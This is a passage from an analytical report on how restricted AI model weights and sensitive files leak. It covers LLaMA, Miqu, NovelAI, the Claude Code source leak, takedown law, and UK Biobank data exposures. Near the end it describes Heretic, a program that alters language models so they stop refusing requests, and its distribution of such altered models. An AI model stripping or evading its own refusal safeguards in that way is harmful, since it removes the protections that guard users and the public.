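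The chance that any one recipient leaks is probably higher just before a planned release than under a permanent restriction. Someone who posts a model that will be free in a few days can reasonably think they are doing little harm and expect little punishment. Penna's joke would not have changed their mind. The owner also has less reason to be careful. The Stable Diffusion developers approved about a thousand people in roughly a week, which can't have left much time to check each one. A laboratory that never intended to publish a file would presumably choose fewer recipients and make the consequences of a leak clearer to them.

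But a planned release also weakens the motive for leaking. Aituts reported that many users were happy to wait for the official SDXL, which they expected to have fewer bugs. If no release is planned, outsiders can get the files only through a leak, and they will keep wanting them as long as the model is worth having.

A permanent restriction also has to hold for much longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model about to be released has a 10 percent chance of leaking in any given week, and that a permanently restricted one has only a 1 percent chance because of better recipients and stronger deterrents. The first model has a 19 percent chance of leaking over a two-week research stage. The second has a 41 percent chance of leaking over a year (1 − 0.99^52), even though it is ten times less likely to leak in any given week.

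Meta had announced no date for opening LLaMA to everyone, yet it leaked in about a week, as quickly as Stable Diffusion and sooner than SDXL 0.9. A fast leak therefore doesn't require a planned release. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had given the model to thousands of recipients and had talked about openness. Measuring the effect of a planned release would require counting the restricted models that stayed restricted, both with and without a release date.

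SDXL 0.9 fits the objection less well than Stable Diffusion does, because Stability AI never put the 0.9 weights under an open licence and had said they were for research only. But the people sharing the leaked weights knew that a better version was weeks away, so the difference is minor.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 7 or 13 days as the typical time before a closely held file leaks. In estimates of how reliable carefully chosen recipients are, these two cases should count for less than the leak of a model its owner meant to keep private. They are better evidence about whether an application form and a ban on redistribution can keep files from spreading after a thousand or so people have downloaded them.

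A planned release also makes a leak less harmful. The public got Stable Diffusion about five days early, and anyone who did harm with it in those days could have done the same the following week. When the owner has planned no release, as with NovelAI, every outside use of the model results from the leak.

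## Miqu: a leak through a customer's employee

In January 2024 an early model from the Paris start-up Mistral AI leaked through one of its paying customers. A developer might expect such customers to guard a model better than research applicants do, because there are fewer of them, they sign contracts, and the developer knows whom to sue.

### Why customers had the files

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, under a licence that let anyone use it. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published the same day, set out the company's commercial plans. Mistral planned to keep releasing open models and also to sell proprietary ones, giving customers the weights and code to run on their own machines or in a private cloud.

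Mistral argued that a company using a hosted model has to let the provider see its data and can change little about how the model behaves. A company with the weights can keep its data in-house and adjust the model itself. But with a gated download, the developer has to trust the customer with its weights, instead of the customer trusting the developer with its data.

OpenAI, by contrast, shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, according to an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else used the models through OpenAI's servers.

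### An anonymous upload

VentureBeat reported that a user called Miqu Dev posted a set of files named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. An anonymous person, possibly the same one, posted a link to them on 4chan that day. The "70b" meant 70 billion weights, slightly more than the largest version of LLaMA.

The description posted with the files, *miqu 70b* by miqudev, is only a few lines long. Miqudev called it the "first model in the potential series", explained how to format prompts, and warned users not to change one setting. Miqudev did not say who had made the model or on what terms people could use it.

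The upload may have happened a few days earlier than VentureBeat thought. Second State (2024), a company that makes software for running AI models, wrote in a blog post from 31 January or 1 February that it happened "6 days ago", which would mean 25 or 26 January. Nexesenex (2024), a Hugging Face user who tested the files, wrote in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* that Meta's programming model CodeLlama 70B came out a few days after Miqu. Nexesenex's CodeLlama tests are dated 30 January, so this also suggests that Miqu appeared before the 28th.

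### How users guessed its origin

The first clue was the prompt format. Developers train chat models with particular markers around the user's message, and different developers use different markers. Miqudev told users to use Mistral's. The name was another hint. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised".

Test scores also supported this. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) quotes a user who found that Miqu scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well models understand emotions. Only GPT-4 scored higher. Miqu beat Mistral Medium, the best model Mistral then offered, which was available only through the company's servers. Second State quotes another user who found that Miqu scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

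Nexesenex examined the files and found that Miqu predicted ordinary text about as well as Meta's openly released Llama 2, so it was probably related to that model. But Miqu could handle about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, eight times as many as Llama 2. One of its settings for tracking word order was 1,000,000, while Llama 2 models usually have 10,000. CodeLlama 70B nominally had the same setting but did much worse on the same tests, so Nexesenex ruled it out. Nexesenex, a French speaker, also found Miqu's French unusually good, which would fit a model from a company in Paris.

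None of these clues was strong by itself. Anyone can train a model to use Mistral's prompt format and give it a suggestive name, and similar test scores don't prove a common origin. Together the clues made Mistral the obvious suspect, but they didn't show how the files had got out. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some people thought Mistral itself had leaked the model, because it had released its model Mixtral as a torrent.

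Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered on Twitter on 31 January, blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". As VentureBeat quotes him, the employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers".

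Mistral's own account of the leak is probably true. It fits what users had already found in the files, and a young company gains little by accusing one of its first customers. But neither the customer nor the employee appears to have spoken publicly, and Mensch had some reason to prefer this account to admitting that Mistral's own staff had leaked the model.

### What the public received

To retrain from Llama 2, Mistral started with Meta's finished weights instead of random ones. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 49 Bioweapon Testing Begins* (2024) thought this was probably "continued pretraining", in which a developer trains an existing model further on a very large amount of new text. Continued pretraining changes a model much more than the light adjustment most users make.

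Mensch did not say whether the old model was Mistral Medium. Many people took his statement as implicit confirmation that it was, and the similar test scores make it likely that the two models were closely related. But he also said that Mistral had made good progress since training the old model, so the leaked model may have been an earlier version of Mistral Medium.

Miqudev posted three versions of the model, quantised to roughly five, four and two bits per weight. The model's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 44 gigabytes plus some overhead at five bits. It is unclear who quantised them. Nexesenex thought miqudev had probably made the two-bit version from a 16-bit original. If so, the customer had received the full weights, and the public got a degraded copy only because the leaker chose to post one. If Mistral gave the customer only quantised files,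 the customer could not have leaked the exact original.

Quantisation only slightly reduced the leak's usefulness. The user 152334H expanded the five-bit version into a 16-bit format that standard software could read, and people built further models from it. The expansion could not undo the rounding, so Labonne was too generous in calling the result "a good unquantized version", but the rounded weights were good enough for most purposes.

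### Mistral did not ask for removal

Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder found any sign that Mistral wanted the files taken down, and the files were still on the site when VentureBeat published its report.

A Hugging Face user did ask for the files to be removed, in the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*. The user cited Mensch's statement and argued that leaving the model up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from sharing their work on the site. The replies were mostly hostile. One person promised to upload the files again if they disappeared, and another was already sharing them by torrent. Someone else said that Mistral did not seem to care, and urged Hugging Face to ask the company before acting.

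Mistral did not try to remove the model, so its survival on Hugging Face does not show how well removal requests work. Six months earlier, Stability AI got at least one user to delete copies of SDXL 0.9 from the same site. Mistral could presumably have done the same, although the torrents would have remained.

Mistral may have decided that an old model wasn't worth a fight. The leak also brought it some good publicity. Slashdot, a technology news site, republished VentureBeat's report under the headline *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*, which made the leak look like a product announcement. A removal campaign would have conflicted with Mistral's reputation for openness. An owner worried about harm to others, or to the model or emulation itself, would have had a stronger reason to try to get the file removed.

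### The watermark

Mensch mentioned the watermark in passing, and Mistral does not appear to have explained it. He could have meant several things. A developer can give each customer slightly different weights, as Meta could have done with LLaMA. It can train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. It can also bias the model's choice of words slightly, so that a statistical test on a long enough text shows which model wrote it.

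The watermark, whatever form it took, did not stop the employee from posting the files or anyone else from using them. It may have helped Mistral trace the leak. Mensch publicly described the person responsible within three to six days of the upload, whereas Meta never said where the LLaMA leak began. But Mistral had so few customers that it could have asked each of them, or the one responsible may have owned up. If every customer's copy carried the same watermark, finding it would have shown that the model was Mistral's but not who leaked it.

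Even a different watermark for each customer would have identified only the customer whose copy leaked. Unless each employee had a separately marked copy, Mistral must have learned that an employee was responsible in some other way, most likely from the customer.

If the employee did the quantising, the watermark also had to survive it, and rounding can erase small changes. Suppose an owner marks a weight by raising it from 0.31 to 0.33. A program that rounds to steps of 0.1 stores both values as 3, which erases the mark. Raising a weight from 0.34 to 0.36 leaves a mark, because the stored number changes from 3 to 4. An owner who marked millions of weights might therefore still recognise a quantised copy from the marks that survive, but one who marked only a few could easily lose them all.

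It is also unclear whether the employee knew about the watermark. A secret watermark can help catch a leaker, but to deter leaks, the owner has to tell recipients about it and convince them that there will be consequences. Mistral did not publicly name the customer or the employee, and it does not appear to have announced any penalty.

### How long the customers had the model

Mensch said that pretraining, the long first stage of training, finished on the day Mistral 7B came out. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives that date as 27 September 2023. Customers could not have received the finished weights before then, so they held them for at most 123 days before the leak, counting to 28 January 2024, or 120 days if the upload happened on 25 January.

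Miqu probably took less than 123 days to leak, since that is the longest time possible. It could follow instructions and hold a conversation, skills that developers usually teach after pretraining, and this would have delayed delivery. Mistral has not published the delivery date, but if the customer received the files in mid-January, Miqu leaked about as fast as LLaMA did. The dates therefore don't show that Mistral's customers kept files safe for longer than Meta's researchers did.

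### How open was "quite openly"?

The Miqu leak could be nearly irrelevant to closely guarded files, because Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". If Mistral had given the weights to anyone who asked, a leak would hardly be surprising.

The other evidence suggests something narrower. Mensch spoke of a few selected customers, and there had been no public download. Mistral's September plan was to give customers the weights and code, so he may have meant that the company was open with them about what was in the model. He was also writing after the leak, when he had a reason to make it sound minor. The watermark also suggests that Mistral cared who had its files.

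Mistral was still probably less worried about this model leaking than a laboratory would be about something it never wanted to release. The model was old, the company's public image depended on openness, and the employee may have thought Mistral would not much mind. Meta's talk of openness had given Shawn Presser a similar reason not to worry about spreading LLaMA. The Miqu leak is therefore better evidence about leaks of early-access software than about leaks of files whose owner has warned every recipient that a leak would do serious harm.

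### Approving a company without vetting its staff

Mistral's arrangement looks strict compared with Meta's approval process for LLaMA. Meta had given its model to thousands of researchers, many of whom it knew only from an application form. Mistral chose a handful of companies and did business with each. The contract terms are not public, but Mistral could presumably have cut off a customer that leaked the model and sued it for damages.

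Those penalties would have fallen mainly on the customer, but it was an employee who decided to leak the files. Mistral had approved the company, and the company chose which staff could access them. Mistral had probably never heard of the person who posted them. Even if it had, background checks don't screen for "over-enthusiastic" employees, and a company might well pick its keenest people to try out an early model.

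Counting companies therefore understates the number of people who could leak the files. Suppose five companies each give one employee access, and each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the files in a year (all invented figures). The chance of at least one leak that year is about 0.5 percent. If 40 people at each company have access, it is about 18 percent, even though the developer has still shared the files with only five companies. Similarly, a laboratory that approved a university professor to receive a brain emulation would not necessarily have vetted the students and system administrators who could copy it from the professor's server.

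In a newsletter about its report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND advised AI developers to give fewer people access and to set up programmes against insider threats. Both measures would have been relevant here, but the insiders worked for a customer. A developer can require these measures by contract but cannot easily check that a customer follows them.

Mistral kept giving customers its weights after the leak. In May 2025 it launched Mistral Medium 3, a proprietary model that customers could run on their own machines with as few as four graphics chips (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). Mistral presumably decided that the sales were worth the risk of another leak.

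## What happened to the copies after each leak

Meta and Anlatan tried to get copies of their leaked models removed, but Mistral didn't try to remove the Miqu files. Meanwhile, users were shrinking the files and mixing them into new models, which soon produced many versions that no longer matched the originals.

### Takedown notices

Both companies relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law protects a website from liability for what its users upload if the site promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The complaint is called a takedown notice, and no judge reviews it first. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so anyone can read the two companies' requests.

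Anlatan's notice is in GitHub's archive under 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the NovelAI breach. Anlatan (2022) complained about a user's repository (a project's shared folder on GitHub) that linked to downloads of the leaked software and contained some of the company's server code. The notice also listed 23 forks (copies of a repository in other users' accounts).

Anlatan wrote that it had caught this user distributing its model and code twice, so being caught the first time had not deterred them. The user may also have tried to make the repository less conspicuous. Its name began with "ImageAI", but 16 of its 23 forks had names beginning with "NovelAI". A fork normally takes its parent's name, so the user probably renamed the repository after most of the forks were made.

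Meta's notice had a much wider reach. On 20 March 2023, 16 days after Shawn Presser published his download script, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub through the firm OpSec Online. The firm named only Presser's repository, "llama-dl", and also asked GitHub to take action against his account. It added that, judging by a sample, all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub can apply a notice to a whole network of forks if the network has more than 100 repositories and the complaint includes such a statement. It applied this one to the whole network, 403 repositories in total.

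Presser's script downloaded LLaMA's weights from elsewhere, so the 403 repositories did not need to contain them. Removing the script made the model harder to find and less convenient to download, but the torrents did not depend on GitHub.

Even this removal was temporary. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, the affected user sent GitHub a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub then restored the material, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action.

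GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the material, unless the copyright owner has started legal action, so GitHub didn't have to decide who was right. Meta may have thought a lawsuit was pointless once the model had spread so widely. It may also have worried about losing, because a court would probably have had to consider whether copyright covers model weights.

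### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright protects things that people create, but a training program sets a model's weights, and no engineer chooses their individual values. For this reason, the law firm Sidley Austin considers US copyright in weights unlikely in its legal guide, Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*. It adds that as of mid-2026, no US court had squarely established that such a copyright exists.

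Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* acknowledges that weights are numbers rather than text in a programming language, but points out that copyright can protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that people can't read. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because compiled software starts as code that somebody wrote. The article's title also raises the possibility of protection under a separate database right. The European Union has such a right, which depends on how much the owner invested in obtaining, checking or presenting the data. The United States has no equivalent.

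A licence may not protect weights that copyright does not cover, even though recipients have to agree to it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that some US courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who dealt with the company, so Meta could in principle have sued the recipient who leaked LLaMA for breaking the licence, but not the people who downloaded the torrent. When they wrote the paper, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts.

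That leaves trade secret law, which can cover weights if the owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret and they are valuable because others don't have them. But *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), by the law firm Venable, warns companies not to confuse takedown with recovery, because courts recognise that wide disclosure can end trade secret protection altogether.

Copyright gives owners of leaked weights a quick way to get files removed, but it probably doesn't cover weights. Trade secret law does, though that protection may end once enough people have a copy. Takedown notices often work anyway, because website operators have little reason to risk a lawsuit over a user's files and many users don't object. When Presser objected, his repository was restored.

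### Shrinking the files

A week after the leak, LLaMA also became much easier to run. The size of a model in bytes is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. For the largest version of LLaMA, with 65 billion weights at 16 bits each, that gives

65 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 130 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes.

Quantising the model to four bits cuts this to 32.5 gigabytes. The table applies the same arithmetic to all four versions.

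| Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| All four | 236 GB | 118 GB | 59 GB |

The 16-bit total is close to the 235 gigabytes that Presser measured. Real four-bit files are somewhat larger than the figures in the last column because they also hold the step sizes. For example, storing one 32-bit step size for every 32 weights would add one bit per weight and bring the largest version to about 41 gigabytes.

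Smaller files also download faster. At 4 megabytes a second, the slower of the torrent speeds in the LLaMA leak, the largest version takes about nine hours to download at 16 bits per weight and a little over two hours at four bits, not counting the step sizes.

On 8 March 2023, five days after the torrent appeared, The Verge reported that downloading LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user. The model took technical skill to set up and had not been trained for conversation. Matthew Di Ferrante, who had checked the leaked files, thought anyone used to setting up servers for complex projects could manage it, but his own workstation had four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Stella Biderman warned in the same article that computing power would be the main constraint.

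Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA. Its main goal, quoted in Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, was "to run the model using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". On 11 March Willison (2023) reported running the seven-billion-weight version on his own MacBook Pro, after Gerganov's script had shrunk it to 4 gigabytes.

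Other people soon had LLaMA running on Windows. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop* describes it running on a Pixel 6 phone and then, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The reporters got the smallest version running at a reasonable speed on a MacBook Air, a laptop with no separate graphics card.

Biderman had been talking about the largest version, and she was right that most people could not run it. Even at four bits, it would not have fitted in an ordinary laptop's memory, although it might have fitted in the 64 gigabytes on Willison's. But it was a mistake to expect this to limit the leak's effects, because the smallest version had leaked too and was good enough to interest a great many people. In 2026, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on running models at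 home.

Hardware delayed widespread use of LLaMA by about a week. Relying on a file being too big or too slow for most people is risky, because any programmer who wants to run it can start working on those problems as soon as the file is public. Shrinking a file by quantising it also makes copies harder to find. The quantised file has a different checksum from the original, so it would get past a website that blocked uploads matching the leaked files.

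### New models from leaked weights

Further training changes a model more than quantising does. On 13 March 2023, ten days after the LLaMA torrent, a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca. They had trained the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they generated with one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca followed instructions much better than LLaMA did, and cost less than $600 to make.

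The Stanford team did not release Alpaca's weights, because Meta's licence restricted what the team could do with them, but it published the examples and the training code. Anyone who had LLaMA, even from the torrent, could repeat the work. Within days, a programmer named Eric Wang had published Alpaca-LoRA, a version that could be trained in hours on one consumer graphics card.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way of training a model without changing its original weights. Much of a language model consists of large square tables of weights. Suppose one such table, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as many of those in the smallest LLaMA do. Ordinary training would adjust all 16.8 million numbers in it. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and learns two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Whoever runs the model uses

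*W* + *B* × *A*

in place of *W*. The two thin tables contain 65,536 numbers between them, 256 times fewer than *W*.

The thin tables form a small file called an adapter, which people can share separately from the model. An adapter for LLaMA contains none of Meta's weights, so there seems to be nothing in it that Meta could ask a website to remove. But it works only with LLaMA, so every good adapter gives people another reason to want the leaked model.

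Merging, the other common method, needs no training at all. The simplest kind takes two models with the same layout and averages their weights. If *a* is a weight in the first model and *b* is the weight in the same position in the second, the merged model has

(1 − *t*) × *a* + *t* × *b*,

where *t* is the share taken from the second model. With *a* = 0.40, *b* = 0.20 and *t* = 0.5, the new weight is 0.30. This usually works only if both models descend from the same parent. Two models trained from different random starting points may store the same ability in quite different places, and averaging them produces nonsense.

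The leaked models were well suited to merging because many other models shared their ancestry. NovelAI's image model descended from Stable Diffusion, as did hundreds of hobbyist models, and Miqu descended from Llama 2, which was just as popular with people who worked on text.

In November 2022, about a month after the NovelAI breach, an anime model called Anything V3 appeared online and quickly became popular. Many users believe it contains NovelAI's weights, which is probable but not certain because its maker did not publish a full recipe. Others merged Anything V3 into their own models. Hobbyists also trained adapters on NovelAI's leaked model, which became a standard starting point for anime art.

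Each merge dilutes the leaked weights. An even merge of a leaked model with an unrelated one takes half of each weight from the leak. A second even merge with another unrelated model reduces that share to a quarter, and a third reduces it to an eighth. There is no obvious point at which the result stops being a copy of the original. A website asked to remove "the leaked model" would have trouble deciding which of these files to delete, and the file names often wouldn't help.

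Miqu's descendants were easier to spot because their makers tended to keep "Miqu" in the name. Midnight Miqu, which became popular for writing fiction, merges 152334H's expanded version of the leaked files with another descendant of Llama 2. Miquliz 120B alternates blocks of layers from Miqu with blocks from a second model to make a larger one. Both were openly available on Hugging Face. Their makers had little reason to hide where the weights came from, because Mistral had not asked for Miqu's removal.

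### Claude Code and Heretic

Two episodes in 2026 show how far takedowns can reach when a company pursues them vigorously. Neither concerns leaked weights.

On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging, which pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 code files on Anthropic's cloud storage. A researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed, and within hours there were copies across GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the update. The leak is evidence about a third route, in which the owner publishes a file by mistake, with no recipient or intruder involved.

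Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub applied the same rule as in Meta's case because the fork network had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had stated that most of the forks infringed as much as the parent repository.

Many of the disabled repositories in this figure were forks of a different repository, which Anthropic had deliberately made public, and contained nothing from the leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* nevertheless treats the figure as the number of copies of the leaked code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and that GitHub could restore the rest. The narrowed request covered about 1 percent of the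 repositories GitHub had first disabled. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said the wider takedown was unintentional.

The narrower takedown had some effect, and PiunikaWeb reported that exact copies of the leaked files became harder to find. By then, however, a Korean developer named Sigrid Jin had used one of OpenAI's programming tools to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. GitHub users bookmarked the rewrite, Claw-Code, about 100,000 times, and it was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April. It is unclear whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright, especially because Anthropic's AI reportedly wrote about 90 percent of the original.

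Someone who reads a program's source code can write a new program that does the same job, but nobody can learn from reading a model's billions of weights how to produce others that work as well. The owner of leaked weights therefore has less to fear from rewrites than the owner of leaked source code, although someone can get a similar result by training a new model to imitate the leaked one's answers.

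The Heretic project is a better example of successful removal. Heretic is a free program that alters language models so they stop refusing requests, and the project also shared models it had altered. In 2026 a firm acting for Meta emailed the project a legal notice about its versions of Llama. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* both report that the project removed all of these versions from the repositories it controlled. Both reports are second-hand, and Techyon's appears to be based on a Reddit post.

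Meta had distributed those Llama models openly under a licence, so the dispute was over what people may do with a released model. Meta may have had a stronger legal position than it would against strangers with a leaked file, since the project had presumably accepted the licence to get the models. The project complied without a lawsuit, but it could only delete its own copies. Anyone who had already downloaded the altered models could keep them, and anyone with Llama and the Heretic program could make them again. The project also announced a mirror of its code in Germany and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one company.

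### What removal can reach

Takedowns work best against a host that can be identified and reached and has something to lose. GitHub acted on Meta's complaint within about a day, and a Hugging Face employee got a user to delete copies of SDXL 0.9. Most people look for models on these sites, so removing copies there probably cuts casual downloads considerably. Removal also takes little effort. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

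A complaint to a host can also help the owner find the leaker. When somebody posted Twitter's source code on GitHub in 2023, Twitter asked for its removal and petitioned a court to identify the uploader, an approach Venable recommends. Identifying the uploader may deter the next leaker, which would matter more to some owners than the removal. It is possible only if the uploader left identifying information, such as an email address or a payment.

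Getting rid of a file altogether means removing every copy. If an owner finds all 97 public copies of a file and has a 95 percent chance of removing each one, independently of the others, the chance of removing them all is 0.95^97, or about 0.7 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each copy, it is only 38 percent. These figures leave out the copies on people's own disks, which the owner can't see.

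Torrents are even harder to stop because they have no central host. The people sharing the file may live in many countries and appear only as IP addresses. A torrent stops working if nobody online has a complete set of pieces, but anyone who kept the files can start it again. None of the leaked models' owners is known to have stopped a torrent.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of which leaked weights people could still download in 2026. No owner is known to have recovered every copy of a leaked model, and it is hard to see how one could prove it had. For planning purposes, a leak of weights that people want should count as permanent from about the first day, because strangers can already have complete copies by then.

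Leaked copies that takedowns cannot remove may eventually fall out of circulation as people stop sharing files they no longer use. Meta gave people a reason to drop the original LLaMA when it released Llama 2, a better model, to almost anyone who asked. People would probably use and share a leaked file for longer if it had no legal substitute.

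## Vetted access to human health data: the record at UK Biobank

Most of the leaked AI models came from developers who had planned a public release or talked about openness, so they are limited evidence about files an owner wants to restrict permanently. UK Biobank, a charity with health data on half a million volunteers, is a useful comparison because it has shared files with vetted researchers since 2012 and has never intended to make them public.

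### How researchers get access

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave biological samples, and agreed that researchers around the world could use their data, including their later health records, for health research in the public interest.

UK Biobank (2026) described its access rules in a June report by an oversight committee of its board. An institution must have a record of genuine health research and be in a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. Each researcher must belong to a recognised research organisation, and staff check the researcher's background. The institution then applies for access for a particular project, explaining what it wants to study, why this is in the public interest and which data it needs. An access committee and Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, review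 the applications.

If UK Biobank approves the project, the institution signs a non-negotiable contract called a Material Transfer Agreement. The agreement forbids the institution to give or sell the data to anyone else and requires it to delete any downloaded data when the project ends, normally after three years. The institution reports every year on who has access. UK Biobank compares the author list of each publication with the researchers registered on the project and asks for an explanation if they don't match.

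Meta's application form for LLaMA was much less demanding than UK Biobank's vetting. UK Biobank also removes names, addresses and exact dates of birth before it shares any data, and replaces each person's identity with a code.

Published figures for the number of researchers vary. Rory Collins, the chief executive, said in March 2026 that there were more than 20,000 approved scientists. *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, gives more than 30,000 registered researchers in over 90 countries. In April 2026 UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers about a problem with access. These figures probably count different groups, since someone can register without working on an approved project. None of them counts the people who downloaded files. The closest figures are about 1,500 institutions with permission to download, and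 more than 4,000 projects that received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank says on its website that downloading was the only feasible way to share so much data when access opened in 2012. It protected the data by removing identifying details, vetting researchers and making their institutions sign a contract. At first, each project received only the data for a specific question. From 2016 or 2017, researchers could also get broader datasets for exploratory work, so a single careless recipient could expose more.

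In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform where researchers could analyse data without downloading it. Whole-genome sequences, which take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), were available only there. Researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank stopped nearly all new downloads and marked its files on the platform as non-downloadable. The change replaced gated downloads with hosted access, but about 3,000 ongoing projects kept the files they had already downloaded, and about 1,200 of them were still running in April 2026.

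The platform also didn't check whether the files researchers downloaded contained participants' records. It let them download files they had made themselves so that they could publish their results. UK Biobank prohibited exporting records and trained researchers on the rules, but a dishonest user could copy records into a new table and download that. UK Biobank was already buying an automatic checking system when people exploited this gap.

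### Data posted with code

The Claude Code leak happened because the owner published a file by mistake. At UK Biobank, recipients have made similar mistakes many times.

Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and many researchers post it on GitHub. If a data table is in the same folder as the code, they can easily upload both. Some researchers use notebooks, which save the code's output alongside the code, so a few rows of data printed during a test can end up online. Deleting the file may not remove the data, because a GitHub repository normally keeps earlier versions and some archives automatically copy public code.

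According to *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, UK Biobank first detected participant data in an online code repository in 2022. Access had opened ten years earlier. Earlier exposures may have been rare, since fewer journals asked for code then, or nobody may have been looking for them.

On 14 March 2026 The Guardian reported that researchers had exposed UK Biobank data dozens of times. *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (Digital Health, 2026) reports that one dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. That is over 80 percent of the study's participants.

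There are two published counts of these exposures. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, a BMJ editorial by Rocher and Morley, reports at least 80 legal takedown notices, reportedly from July to December 2025, citing The Guardian's investigation. *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* counts 110 notices sent by UK Biobank to GitHub, targeting 197 repositories that belonged to 170 developers. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford who tracked the notices, posted it under the username Cynddl on the day the government announced that UK Biobank data was for sale online. A figure of 198 known exposures, also credited to Rocher, is probably these 197 repositories plus the sale.

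None of these figures is the number of approved researchers who leaked data, and it is unclear whether that number is higher or lower. The figures may be too high because several repositories may hold copies of one file. UK Biobank can also ask its own researchers to delete a file, so it probably sends notices mainly about people it can't identify or reach, some of whom may have copied the data from someone else's repository. The figures may be too low because UK Biobank doesn't need to send a notice when a researcher deletes a file on request.

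People disagree about how much harm an exposed file could do. A volunteer gave a Guardian reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find her hospital records in the exposed data. Collins replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. Rocher and Morley argue that a few common facts are often enough to single out one person's record.

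A rough calculation supports Rocher and Morley. Most participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so their birth dates span roughly 360 months, with about 1,400 participants born in each. If one in a thousand had a particular operation in a particular year, knowing someone's birth month and the year of their operation would leave only one or two matching records. A relative or colleague could easily know both. Collins wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had been identified unwillingly, but a person who looked up a colleague's diagnoses would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

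UK Biobank has since made accidental leaks less likely. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run a checking tool on new files before posting code on GitHub. Researchers also had to register their accounts on such sites by that date, which should make it easier to find the person responsible for a leak. According to its guidance for researchers, UK Biobank searches newly public code within 24 hours on the main sites, including GitHub, its Chinese counterpart Gitee, and Hugging Face, but a stranger could still copy a file in that time.

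### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

Rocher and Morley's editorial came out on 14 April 2026, according to the summary Rocher's research group posted, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026). The same day, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba.

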